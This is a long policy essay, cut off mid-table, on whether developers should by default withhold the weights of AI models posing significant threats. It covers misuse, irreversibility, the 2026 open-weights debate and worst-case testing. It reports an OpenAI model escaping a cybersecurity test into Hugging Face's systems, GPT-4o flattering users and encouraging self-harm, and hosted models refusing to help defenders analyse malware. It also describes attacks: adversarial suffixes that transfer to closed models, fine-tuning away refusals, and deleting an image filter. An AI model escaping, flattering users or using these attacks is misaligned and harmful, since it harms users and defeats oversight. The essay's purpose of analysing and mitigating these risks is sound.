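# A default against open-sourcing AI models that pose significant threats

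## Open weights and the recommended default

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and some twenty co-authors, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, recommended that developers consider a default for models that pose significant threats. The developer would release such a model without publishing its weights, at least at first, unless the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

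### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) divides a model into parts that a developer can share or withhold separately. The architecture is the code that specifies the model's layers and how they connect. The weights are the numerical values in that structure. Training code adjusts the weights over many rounds until the model does well on its training tasks, and inference code runs the trained model.

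Most of the expense of a model goes into finding its weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that experts from more than 30 countries advised on. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting file of weights usually took up less than 256 gigabytes when Seger and colleagues wrote. Anyone with the architecture and the weights can write the missing inference code, or have a chatbot write it, and run the model without paying for the training. Such a file is easy to leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public.

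Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. A hospital might train a general model on a large set of radiological images, and a community whose language the original developer neglected might train it on texts in that language. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and costs far less than making the original model. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model's outputs. Seger and colleagues thought a graduate-level course in machine learning would provide enough skill to fine-tune a model, though experience helps when a training run goes wrong.

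With hosted access, the user types into a website, or sends requests from a program through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return the output. The user never holds the weights. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, and they can inspect the examples that customers supply. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can block it, log it, ban the sender, or switch the model off.

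Many people want a downloaded model because it runs on their own machines and sends nothing back. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to a particular task, pay only for computing, and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights.

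### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", a term that Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes as imprecise but evocative shorthand. In software, an open-source licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute the source code for any purpose. An AI model has no single equivalent of source code, and most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code to themselves. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under a permissive licence, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that information about how OpenAI trained them is not open. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, includes the freedom to study a model in its definition of open-source AI, and it is hard to study a model properly without knowing how it was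 trained.

Licences complicate matters further. Llama 2's licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade anyone to train other language models on Llama 2's outputs. Meta still advertised the model as open source, and the Open Source Initiative objected.

Seger and colleagues count a model as open-source if at least its architecture and trained weights are publicly available at no cost, whatever the licence. This definition is sensible for a discussion of misuse because licence terms will not deter someone planning a serious crime, and a developer can hardly enforce them against users it cannot see. Publishing the training data and code as well would make a model easier to reproduce and study, but publishing the weights is what gives other people a working model. From here on, "open-sourcing" therefore means publishing the weights.

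### What publication changes

The most immediate change is to safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Many are filters outside the model that check its inputs and outputs. A developer can release these filters with the weights, but the recipient can leave them out. Users could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of inference code. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the model has been trained to decline certain requests, but fine-tuning can disable these too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), which Seger also co-wrote, counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

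Users trick hosted models with cleverly worded prompts, but someone who holds a model's weights has stronger methods, and these can produce attacks that also work on other models. Seger and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. Adding certain strings of characters to a request made the model comply with it. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

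Stripping out a filter is much easier than teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks, which requires suitable data, computing power and expertise. The largest open-weight models are also demanding even to run, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the risk of their misuse mainly with well-resourced actors. But a single such actor can alter a model and pass the copy on to people who could never have produced it.

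Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also loses the ability to see what people do with the model. A company that hosts its model can ask customers who they are, look for patterns of misuse and enforce its rules. Nobody can do this once people have downloaded the weights. Casper and colleagues add that researchers also struggle to find out how far open-weight models have spread and what effects they have had. This makes it harder to judge later whether publishing a given model did harm, so a lack of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a hosted one.

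Finally, the developer cannot take the weights back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If evaluators had found something similar in gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading over 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies they had. It could have published a corrected version, but no one would have had to install it, and users who wanted the flaw would have had good reason to keep the old one. Platforms can delete a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but this does not remove copies people have already downloaded.

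### The text of the recommendation

Seger and colleagues propose the default in the first of the five recommendations that end their 2023 paper. They ask developers and governments to accept that publishing the weights of certain very capable models will be too dangerous, "at least initially", and then write that "model developers should consider a default policy of pursuing release through alternative methods". The default applies only when the developer finds both that the model poses significant threats and that the benefits of open-sourcing it do not outweigh the risks.

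The paper's examples of such threats are material help with developing biological or chemical weapons, successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, and highly effective manipulation and persuasion. It does not say how large a threat must be to count as significant. It comes closest when it defines the extreme risks it is mainly concerned with as significant physical harm or disruption to key societal functions. A footnote to that definition refers to earlier work that set the threshold at, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One could at least try to measure a bioweapons risk against that threshold, but it is hard to know how to begin doing so for persuasion.

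The recommendation covers "highly capable foundation models", which are general-purpose models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. Seger and colleagues avoid the more common phrase "frontier models" because a model that could help someone attack a power grid can still do so after better models are released. This matters a good deal for open-weight models, which are usually somewhat behind the frontier. The paper does not cover specialised systems, such as drug-discovery tools that a chemist could use to design poisons, though Seger and colleagues advise similar care with them.

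Seger and colleagues write that developers "should consider" a default against open-sourcing, which stops short of telling them to adopt one. In one footnote they say they do not mean that a given model should never be open-sourced, because society may become more resilient and defenders may develop new techniques. In another they say they do not claim that existing models are already too risky, and they make no prediction about the next generation. This is in slight tension with an earlier passage, where they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to bring about specific extreme risks, but one can prepare for a risk without predicting it. The paper is not a call to stop publishing the models of 2023, and readers who remember it that way are mistaken.

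### Where the disagreement lies

The core advice is not to publish a model when the risks exceed the benefits, which is close to a truism. A company that publishes everything it makes and a company that publishes nothing could both accept it without changing what they do, each confident that its own estimate of risks and benefits justifies this. The recommendation can change anyone's conduct only through its answers to harder questions about who has to prove what, how to weigh the risks and benefits, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

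Seger and colleagues' wording on the burden of proof shifts within a few lines. They first advise against open-sourcing a model if the risks outweigh the benefits, but their default is against open-sourcing unless the benefits outweigh the risks. In theory, the two rules differ only when risks and benefits are exactly equal, which hardly matters. But nobody knows the size of either, and an honest assessment will often end with two wide, overlapping ranges that don't establish which is larger.

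Suppose tests show that a model guides novices through some of the steps in growing a pathogen, but the testers cannot say whether this help would make a difference in a real laboratory. Given these results, the default determines whether the developer publishes the weights. The developer publishes if it may withhold only after someone has shown that the risks exceed the benefits, and withholds if it may publish only after someone has shown that the benefits exceed the risks.

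The paper is not entirely clear about which of these it means. Read literally, the default applies only when a developer finds that the benefits fail to outweigh the risks, so an inconclusive assessment would not trigger it. But a default that lapsed whenever the evidence was unclear would serve little purpose. The more useful reading, which makes the proposal worth debating, is that developers should release a threatening model by other methods unless someone has made the case for publishing its weights.

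How to weigh harms against benefits is just as open to dispute. One can count all the harm a published model might contribute to, or only its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. The second method seems fairer, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one. Benefits raise a similar problem. Seger and colleagues want developers to ask whether they could provide the benefits of open-sourcing by other means, which implies that only benefits unavailable through hosted access and similar methods should count in favour of publication. An advocate of open models who counts all the good that publication does will reach a different total from the same facts.

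Whether the default applies depends on what the developer finds, and the developer has commercial and reputational interests in the answer. Seger and colleagues recommend external assessments. They doubt that every developer will adopt such standards voluntarily, so they also want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

### Why the question is live in 2026

In 2023, most of the models the default was meant for did not yet exist. Seger and colleagues judged that AI had arguably not yet passed the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues report that two years later, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A developer in that position can no longer treat the first condition in Seger and colleagues'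 paper as hypothetical.

The same doubt now applies to open-weight models, because they are close behind closed ones. The best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months, according to measurements by AISI and in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. People also use them heavily. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

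Hall also describes an incident from the same summer that shows why the question is difficult for both sides. An experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. It turned instead to a Chinese open-weight model, whose looser restrictions helped the defenders but would have been just as useful to an attacker.

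Chinese policy has not settled the question either. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a forced retreat from openness since DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared in January 2025, but that open releases have continued. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and, in the next point of the same speech, for security and controllability. Webster thinks Beijing insists on both and has yet to decide how to balance them. Developers have begun to draw their own distinctions. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for publishing its weights.

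## Why make withholding the default

A default is a rule for what to do when the evidence leaves a question open. It puts the burden of proof on one side, and if that side fails to meet the required standard, the other side wins without having to prove anything. A court acquits a defendant if the prosecution cannot prove guilt, even if the jurors think guilt is quite likely. Medicines regulators, by contrast, keep a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it works and is acceptably safe. Each rule reflects a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

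Seger and colleagues propose withholding models that pose significant threats by default. As with medicines, a developer could publish such a model once it had good enough evidence that publishing was worth the risk. Under a ban, the developer would have to wait for the law to change, however good its evidence.

A default and case-by-case judgement both require someone to assess each model, but they differ when the assessment is inconclusive. Under case-by-case judgement, the developer has no rule for that outcome and will probably make whichever choice favours its business model. A default announced in advance takes away some of that freedom, because the developer can still depart from it but then owes an explanation.

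When openness is the default, whoever wants to restrict a model has to justify doing so. Seger and colleagues keep that default for most models and reverse it only for those above a threshold of danger. A developer could therefore avoid the default against release by not testing for dangerous capabilities. The proposal closes this loophole, at least in principle, by asking developers who intend to publish a highly capable model to assess it more thoroughly than they otherwise would and to let testers fine-tune it before release.

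Defaults also vary in strength. A weak one only breaks ties, while a very strong one might require near-certainty that publication is safe, which for a general-purpose model would amount to a ban. Seger and colleagues do not say how strong theirs should be, but the argument for having a default implies that the right strength depends on how bad the harm could be, what would be lost by delaying publication, and how much the developer can expect to learn by waiting.

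### The argument in numbers

The case for withholding by default has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some models could help people cause extreme harm.
2. A developer can stop withholding a model at any time, but it cannot undo publication.
3. Waiting brings information about whether the harm is real.
4. Other methods of release keep much of the benefit in the meantime.
5. Uncertainty about the harm should therefore count against publication.

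Economists know this form of argument from environmental policy. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea of quasi-option value, the expected gain from delaying an irreversible decision until more is known. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The income from farming is certain, but the value of the forest is not yet known. In the chapter's figures, clearing the forest at once is better than committing to preserve it forever, but waiting one period and clearing it only if it turns out to be worth little is better than either. This holds even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

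The same calculation works for a model, here with invented numbers. Suppose that publishing the weights now would bring 8 units of benefit but might also cause 100 units of harm. The developer could instead withhold the weights until it finds out whether the harm is real, though the delay would reduce the benefit by 2 units. If the harm is not real, the developer publishes late and society gains 6 units. If it is real, the developer never publishes, and society neither gains nor loses.

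At a 10 per cent chance of harm, publishing now yields 8 − 10 = −2 on average, while waiting yields 90 per cent of 6, or 5.4. At a 1 per cent chance, publishing now yields 7 and waiting yields 5.94. The two options are equally good when 8 − 100p = 6(1 − p), where p is the chance of harm, so p is 2/94, or about 2.1 per cent.

| Chance that the harm is real | Publish now | Wait and find out | Wait and learn nothing |
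|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 5.94 | 5 |
| 5% | 3 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 10% | −2 | 5.4 | 0 |

Above 8 per cent, publishing does more harm than good on average, so a developer that compares the two will withhold the weights even if it ignores the value of waiting. Between 2.1 and 8 per cent, publishing is still worthwhile on average, but waiting is better. At 5 per cent, for example, the expected benefit of 8 exceeds the expected harm of 5, so a developer following the exact wording of the 2023 recommendation would publish when it should wait. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a somewhat stricter rule than the one Seger and colleagues proposed, under which the benefits must exceed the risks by enough to make up for what the developer could have learned first.

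The benefit of delay depends on what the developer learns during it. In the last column of the table, the developer learns nothing and picks the better of publishing late and never publishing. At 1 and 5 per cent, the delay loses it 2 units. At 10 per cent, it still does better than by publishing immediately, but only because publishing was expected to do more harm than good from the start, and it could have decided on the first day never to publish.

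Real tests fall somewhere in between. If they catch a real harm only half the time and never raise a false alarm, the break-even doubles to about 4.3 per cent. So a developer that invokes the default ought to say what it expects to find out, how, and by when, because otherwise it has no grounds for claiming that waiting has value.

### Whether the harm is more than speculation

The real probabilities are hard to estimate. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in the online publication AI Frontiers, argues that confidence in an estimate is part of the risk, so a shaky estimate of a catastrophe should not justify the same measures as a solid one. As evidence that current estimates are shaky, it cites the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which found no scientific consensus on the risk that AI will manipulate public opinion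 and no clear picture of AI's real-world effect on the making of pandemic pathogens.

The writer also judged, in August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Later evidence weighs against this. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe companies that could no longer rule out their models giving meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. The premise requires only that models could pose a significant threat, and the evidence now supports that, at least for biology.

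Speculation is still a problem when the imagined harm is very large. If the harm is 10,000 units rather than 100, the break-even probability falls to 0.02 per cent, which is too small for any test to distinguish from zero. Anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could then justify withholding almost any model. The best protection is to require evidence about the particular model before the default applies, which is the purpose of the "significant threats" condition. Critics can fairly object if a developer treats this condition as a formality.

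### Whether withholding can really be undone

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses an economic model to compare the costs and benefits of different ways to release a dangerous AI model. Publishing the weights carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall them. But Commey points out that controlled access can also bring one-time losses if an intruder compromises the provider, a government captures it, or many services that depend on it fail together. The main calculation sets these losses at zero and then varies them, so the contrast between reversible controlled access and irreversible publication is partly an assumption. It would be a poor assumption in a country with a single provider and an overbearing government.

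Withholding a model also does harm that can't be undone, for instance to a patient who would have benefited from research that the model made possible. Environmental economists face a similar problem with global warming. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which people sometimes give as a reason to wait for better science, but the warming that builds up during the delay may also be permanent. The OECD concludes that the analysis has to include both.

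The asymmetry still holds, but it is weaker. Most losses from withholding build up month by month, and the developer can stop adding to them by publishing. It has no comparable way to stop the harm from a published model. The losses before publication still count against waiting, and where they are large, they raise the break-even point.

Developers can reverse a decision to withhold a model, but they may never do so. A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights, and a model withheld "at least initially" can stay withheld permanently without anyone deciding that it should. Seger and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. The AI Frontiers commentary reports that Meta, long the leading American champion of open models, delayed its largest one and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep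 its most capable future models closed. Outsiders cannot tell whether those concerns or the cost of the models mattered more. Publishing a date for reconsidering the decision would at least make it harder to withhold a model indefinitely through neglect.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

The economist Joshua Gans raises the most serious objection to delay. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) examines proposals to hold AI back until its harms are understood, and finds that whether to do so depends on how regulators learn. If they learn by watching people use the technology, a delay postpones the learning along with the harm. Faster adoption is then generally better, because problems emerge sooner and regulators can react to them. On this view, testers who kept a model in a laboratory for a year might still know little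 about what criminals would do with it.

But Gans also finds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible, and a developer can't take back published weights the way it can end hosted access. Publishing the weights is also a poor way to learn, since nobody can monitor downloaded copies. Gans's reasoning is therefore an argument against withholding a model entirely, but it supports early hosted release at least as well as it supports publishing the weights.

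A developer that only hosts its model can't learn from its logs how people would use the model after stripping out its safeguards and fine-tuning it on their own data, because those changes require the weights. Testers who have the weights can try some of this before release, though they have less time and fewer ideas than the whole world would.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The firm cares less about the harms than society does, or gains more than its share of the successes. The regulator does not know what the firm has privately learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The limit caps how much the technology may grow in each period, and the regulator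 adjusts it as evidence comes in. They also allow for side effects that appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough, so scaling it up quickly would not reveal them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a different model and similarly conclude that when society can learn about the risks over time, adoption should start slowly and accelerate.

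These results fit hosted models well but published weights badly. The developer of a hosted model can gradually admit more users or offer more functions. Publishing the weights puts the model in everyone's control at once, so a speed limit can only change the publication date. If anything, this strengthens the case for learning as much as possible before publishing.

It is less clear how long before release safety research should be done. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is about pauses in developing AI, but part of its analysis also applies to release. It gives two reasons why it may be better to do safety research later. Stronger models can make the research more productive, and knowledge gained early loses value as models change. In one illustration, half of what researchers know remains useful after each unit of progress in capability. But delay leaves no protection against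 hazards that arise before the research is done, and if research is equally productive at all times and its results keep their value, doing it first is best.

The difficulty with withholding weights is that a release loses value while the developer waits. Testing one model may provide only half of the information the developer needs about the next, so it may have to delay each generation. Models also become outdated quickly. If a delay removed 6 of the 8 units of benefit instead of 2, the break-even in the example would rise from 2.1 to 6.1 per cent. A few months of well-planned testing is therefore easier to defend than an open-ended wait.

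There is little evidence on how much the value of waiting matters in practice, and none of it concerns AI. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but had a much smaller effect than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. AI may well be similar, with better estimates of harm and benefit changing more decisions than any refinement of the theory.

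### Whether other methods keep the benefit

In the worked example, waiting loses only 2 of 8 units. That is plausible if people can use the model in other ways in the meantime, such as through a website or, for vetted researchers, through special access. Seger and colleagues concede that such methods do not make up for everything lost by withholding the weights.

People with only hosted access to a model mainly lack independence from the host, which even generous access cannot give them. A customer of a hosted model, for instance, has only the provider's promise of privacy. A regulator with the weights can search for hidden faults without asking permission. Many people also use the freedom to adapt a model. According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama by August 2025.

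Seger and colleagues reply that publishing weights distributes power less than its supporters think. Training a leading model takes money, data and computing power that few organisations have, even if anyone can download the result. The original developer can also add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. They think publication does most to widen participation in building AI and least to give the public a say in how companies and governments control it.

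This reply reduces the benefit without replacing it, which is one of the strongest points for supporters of open models. Defenders of the default can also answer that it applies only to threatening models. A firm that wants independence can run a less capable open model and lose little, unless its work requires the most capable one. The strength of this answer therefore depends largely on whether people will need open models at the frontier, the most advanced level of capability at a given time.

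### Openness by default at the frontier

According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Meta were converging in 2025 on an unspoken rule of publishing models somewhat behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models two days before GPT-5, which was more capable and closed. The writer warns that if frontier AI becomes indispensable, this rule will lead to "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent their basic tools from a handful of companies.

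The writer would therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Many of those measures do not involve changing the model. Banks can block suspicious transactions, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and firms that synthesise DNA can control who receives it. The writer would still accept restrictions on technology with no plausible lawful use and, if necessary, rules requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document their reasons for release.

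That last concession brings the writer closer to Seger and colleagues than the rhetoric suggests. Both want outsiders to examine a model before publication and accept that some models should stay closed. They disagree about models whose examination is inconclusive, which the writer would publish.

To support this, the commentary compares AI with speech, groceries, electricity and the web, which nobody would restrict without compelling evidence of harm. Groceries and electricity are weak comparisons because regulators can recall contaminated food and disconnect faulty wiring, while the writer admits that a published model may be impossible to withdraw. Speech is a better comparison, since nobody can take back a published book either, yet free societies put the burden of proof on the censor. So irreversibility alone cannot justify withholding a model by default. There must also be some evidence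 that the particular model could cause much greater harm than a book is likely to.

The writer's stronger point is that licensing schemes and liability for misuse by third parties burden developers of open models, who cannot control the copies, more than companies that host their own models. A default written into law could drive out open developers whose models are harmless because they cannot afford to prove it. This is a reason to keep the threshold high and the required assessment affordable for small developers. The point applies less to a default that developers adopt voluntarily.

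### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The argument moved from essays to industry politics in the summer of 2026, after reports that some American officials were considering barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI, which offer mostly closed models, signed that weekend, while Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not. The letter's text is in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

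The signatories argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", which is the central fact behind the case for withholding, but they deny that prohibition is the right response. They write that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

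Most of the letter concerns what governments should forbid, and a developer could agree with all of that and still withhold a dangerous model. Google and OpenAI signed it without committing to publish anything. The letter conflicts with the default mainly in its standard of evidence, which is ambiguously worded. If a harm counts as demonstrated when testers show in a laboratory that a model can cause it, the signatories' position is close to that of Seger and colleagues. If a harm counts only after somebody has suffered it, the standard suits products that a company can recall but not model weights, which can't be recalled once published.

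Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, but he wrote that it had never advocated one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks banning American companies from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, since the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, act against the large-scale copying of closed models through their outputs, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and doubts it especially for biology. He writes that whether open models pose a greater risk is "something that should emerge from testing, rather than be decided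 in advance".

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest, but the proposal does not explicitly favour closed models, which would take the same tests. Its weakness is that tests are often inconclusive, as they were for the companies that could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. Those companies could add safeguards to the models they hosted. A developer about to publish weights has fewer options and needs a rule for inconclusive results, which Amodei does not supply. However, mandatory testing is itself a mild form of withholding by default, because developers could not publish a model until it had been tested.

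### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a tiered rule under which a model becomes more open as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could remain freely downloadable. Developers of frontier models that exceed set risk thresholds but have clear scientific value would give access only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. If no form of release is safe, the model should stay unreleased, even if that leaves most of the world without it.

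Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies reach opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks do not measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so the comparison does not show that R1 was equally risky, but it does show how little the public learns when each company sets its own threshold and evaluates its own models.

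Özcan and colleagues also answer those who would wait for proof of harm. They write that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models has not happened, but that nobody should mistake this for evidence of safety while capabilities are rising so fast. That reasoning is sound for an irreversible decision. The scheme's graded access is also an improvement, since a developer with inconclusive results can widen access by one step instead of choosing between full access and none.

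The tiered scheme places a heavier burden on publication than the 2023 recommendation does. Seger and colleagues would let a developer publish a somewhat risky model if the benefits were large enough. The tiered scheme could give vetted researchers access to a risky model of great scientific value, but it would allow publication only with credible evidence that the risks are under control. This may be right for the worst dangers. For lesser dangers, it could block publication that is worth the risk. In the worked example, a developer facing a 1 per cent chance of harm does better to publish at once, but it could hardly claim to have shown that its model is safe.

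## How a developer finds that a model poses a significant threat

Every version of the default depends on whether a particular model poses a "significant threat", which Seger and colleagues do not define. To apply the default, a developer has to say how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and who could cause it with the model but not without it.

### Severity, likelihood and actors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, has one of the more specific definitions in use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. This definition specifies the harm and the actor and counts only the risk the model adds, but it doesn't account for how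 many novices would try to create such threats.

A fuller definition would use the expected harm that the model adds. If n people of a certain kind would each attempt an attack that does harm H if it succeeds, and the model raises each person's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the added expected harm is n × (p₁ − p₀) × H. The total is the sum over every kind of actor. In an invented example, a model adds one expected successful attack if it raises the chance of success from zero to 0.1 per cent for each of a thousand novices, or from 20 to 30 per cent for each of ten trained biologists.

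The two cases are equally bad but need different tests. A trial with trained biologists might detect a rise of ten percentage points, but testers would need about 3,000 novices to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one succeed. Neither trial would measure n, which depends on how many people want to commit such a crime, and AI developers have no special knowledge of that.

A finding that a model poses a threat means little unless the developer specifies which actors it considered. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers routinely leave this vague, and proposes describing each actor by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. "Novice" could mean a student with a free weekend or a well-funded group with two years to spare, and a model that is useless to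 the student might be valuable to the group. Zhang wants developers to fix the profile before testing, as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial, so that nobody can choose a profile to suit the results.

### From a score to a threat

According to Zhang, developers test for dangerous capabilities in three main ways: automated tests, probing by experts, and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Uplift trials come closest to measuring p₁ − p₀. Automated tests are cheaper and far more common, but they produce a capability score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completes. Many of these tasks, such as finding the mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure, are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

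A test score is evidence of a threat only if the tasks include the steps that stop attackers, the model can complete those steps in sequence, and the attacker can supply whatever the model can't, such as materials or a way into a network. Testers can build some of these conditions into the test. One of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. But nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Completing the range shows that a model can attack a badly defended company, but testers still have to guess how it would do against a bank's security team.

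Low scores are sometimes easier to interpret than high ones. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model's failure in their simulated networks is strong evidence that it lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need, while success would not prove that it is highly dangerous.

### Testing what others could make of the model

Until 2025, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. These refusal rates can make a dangerous model look harmless because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, an attacker can modify the model after its release. In one of their biology tests, the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After further training, it beat the human experts' score on the same test.

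Worst-case testing deals with this by having the developer modify the model as a capable attacker might and then measure what it can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai published in November 2026, calls such tests a necessary step before publishing weights. It also says auditors should have full access to the weights, because only questioning a model and reading its answers gives a lower bound on the worst it could do.

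According to the framework, an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower capability than a hosted one. A host can screen requests and ban customers, whereas an open-weight model is available to every kind of actor at once. A test score that is tolerable for a hosted model may therefore be too high for an open-weight one.

This reasoning is right, but a developer could easily count the same danger twice. The framework's threshold for the model "as released" is lower partly because attackers will improve on that version. A developer that has tested a modified version has already accounted for this. It should still leave some margin, because more people can use a published model than a hosted one, and they will keep finding better ways to modify it for as long as copies exist.

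Few developers do this kind of testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's criteria for evaluating open weights properly, and most met none. There are signs of improvement. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a DeepSeek policy of testing, without the safeguards of its hosted service, any model it plans to publish.

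### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The best-documented worst-case test is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one of this quality from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to refuse almost nothing, without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity.

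They compared the results with those of three leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High capability in both fields, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below High too.

| Test | Task | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
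| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory procedures | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
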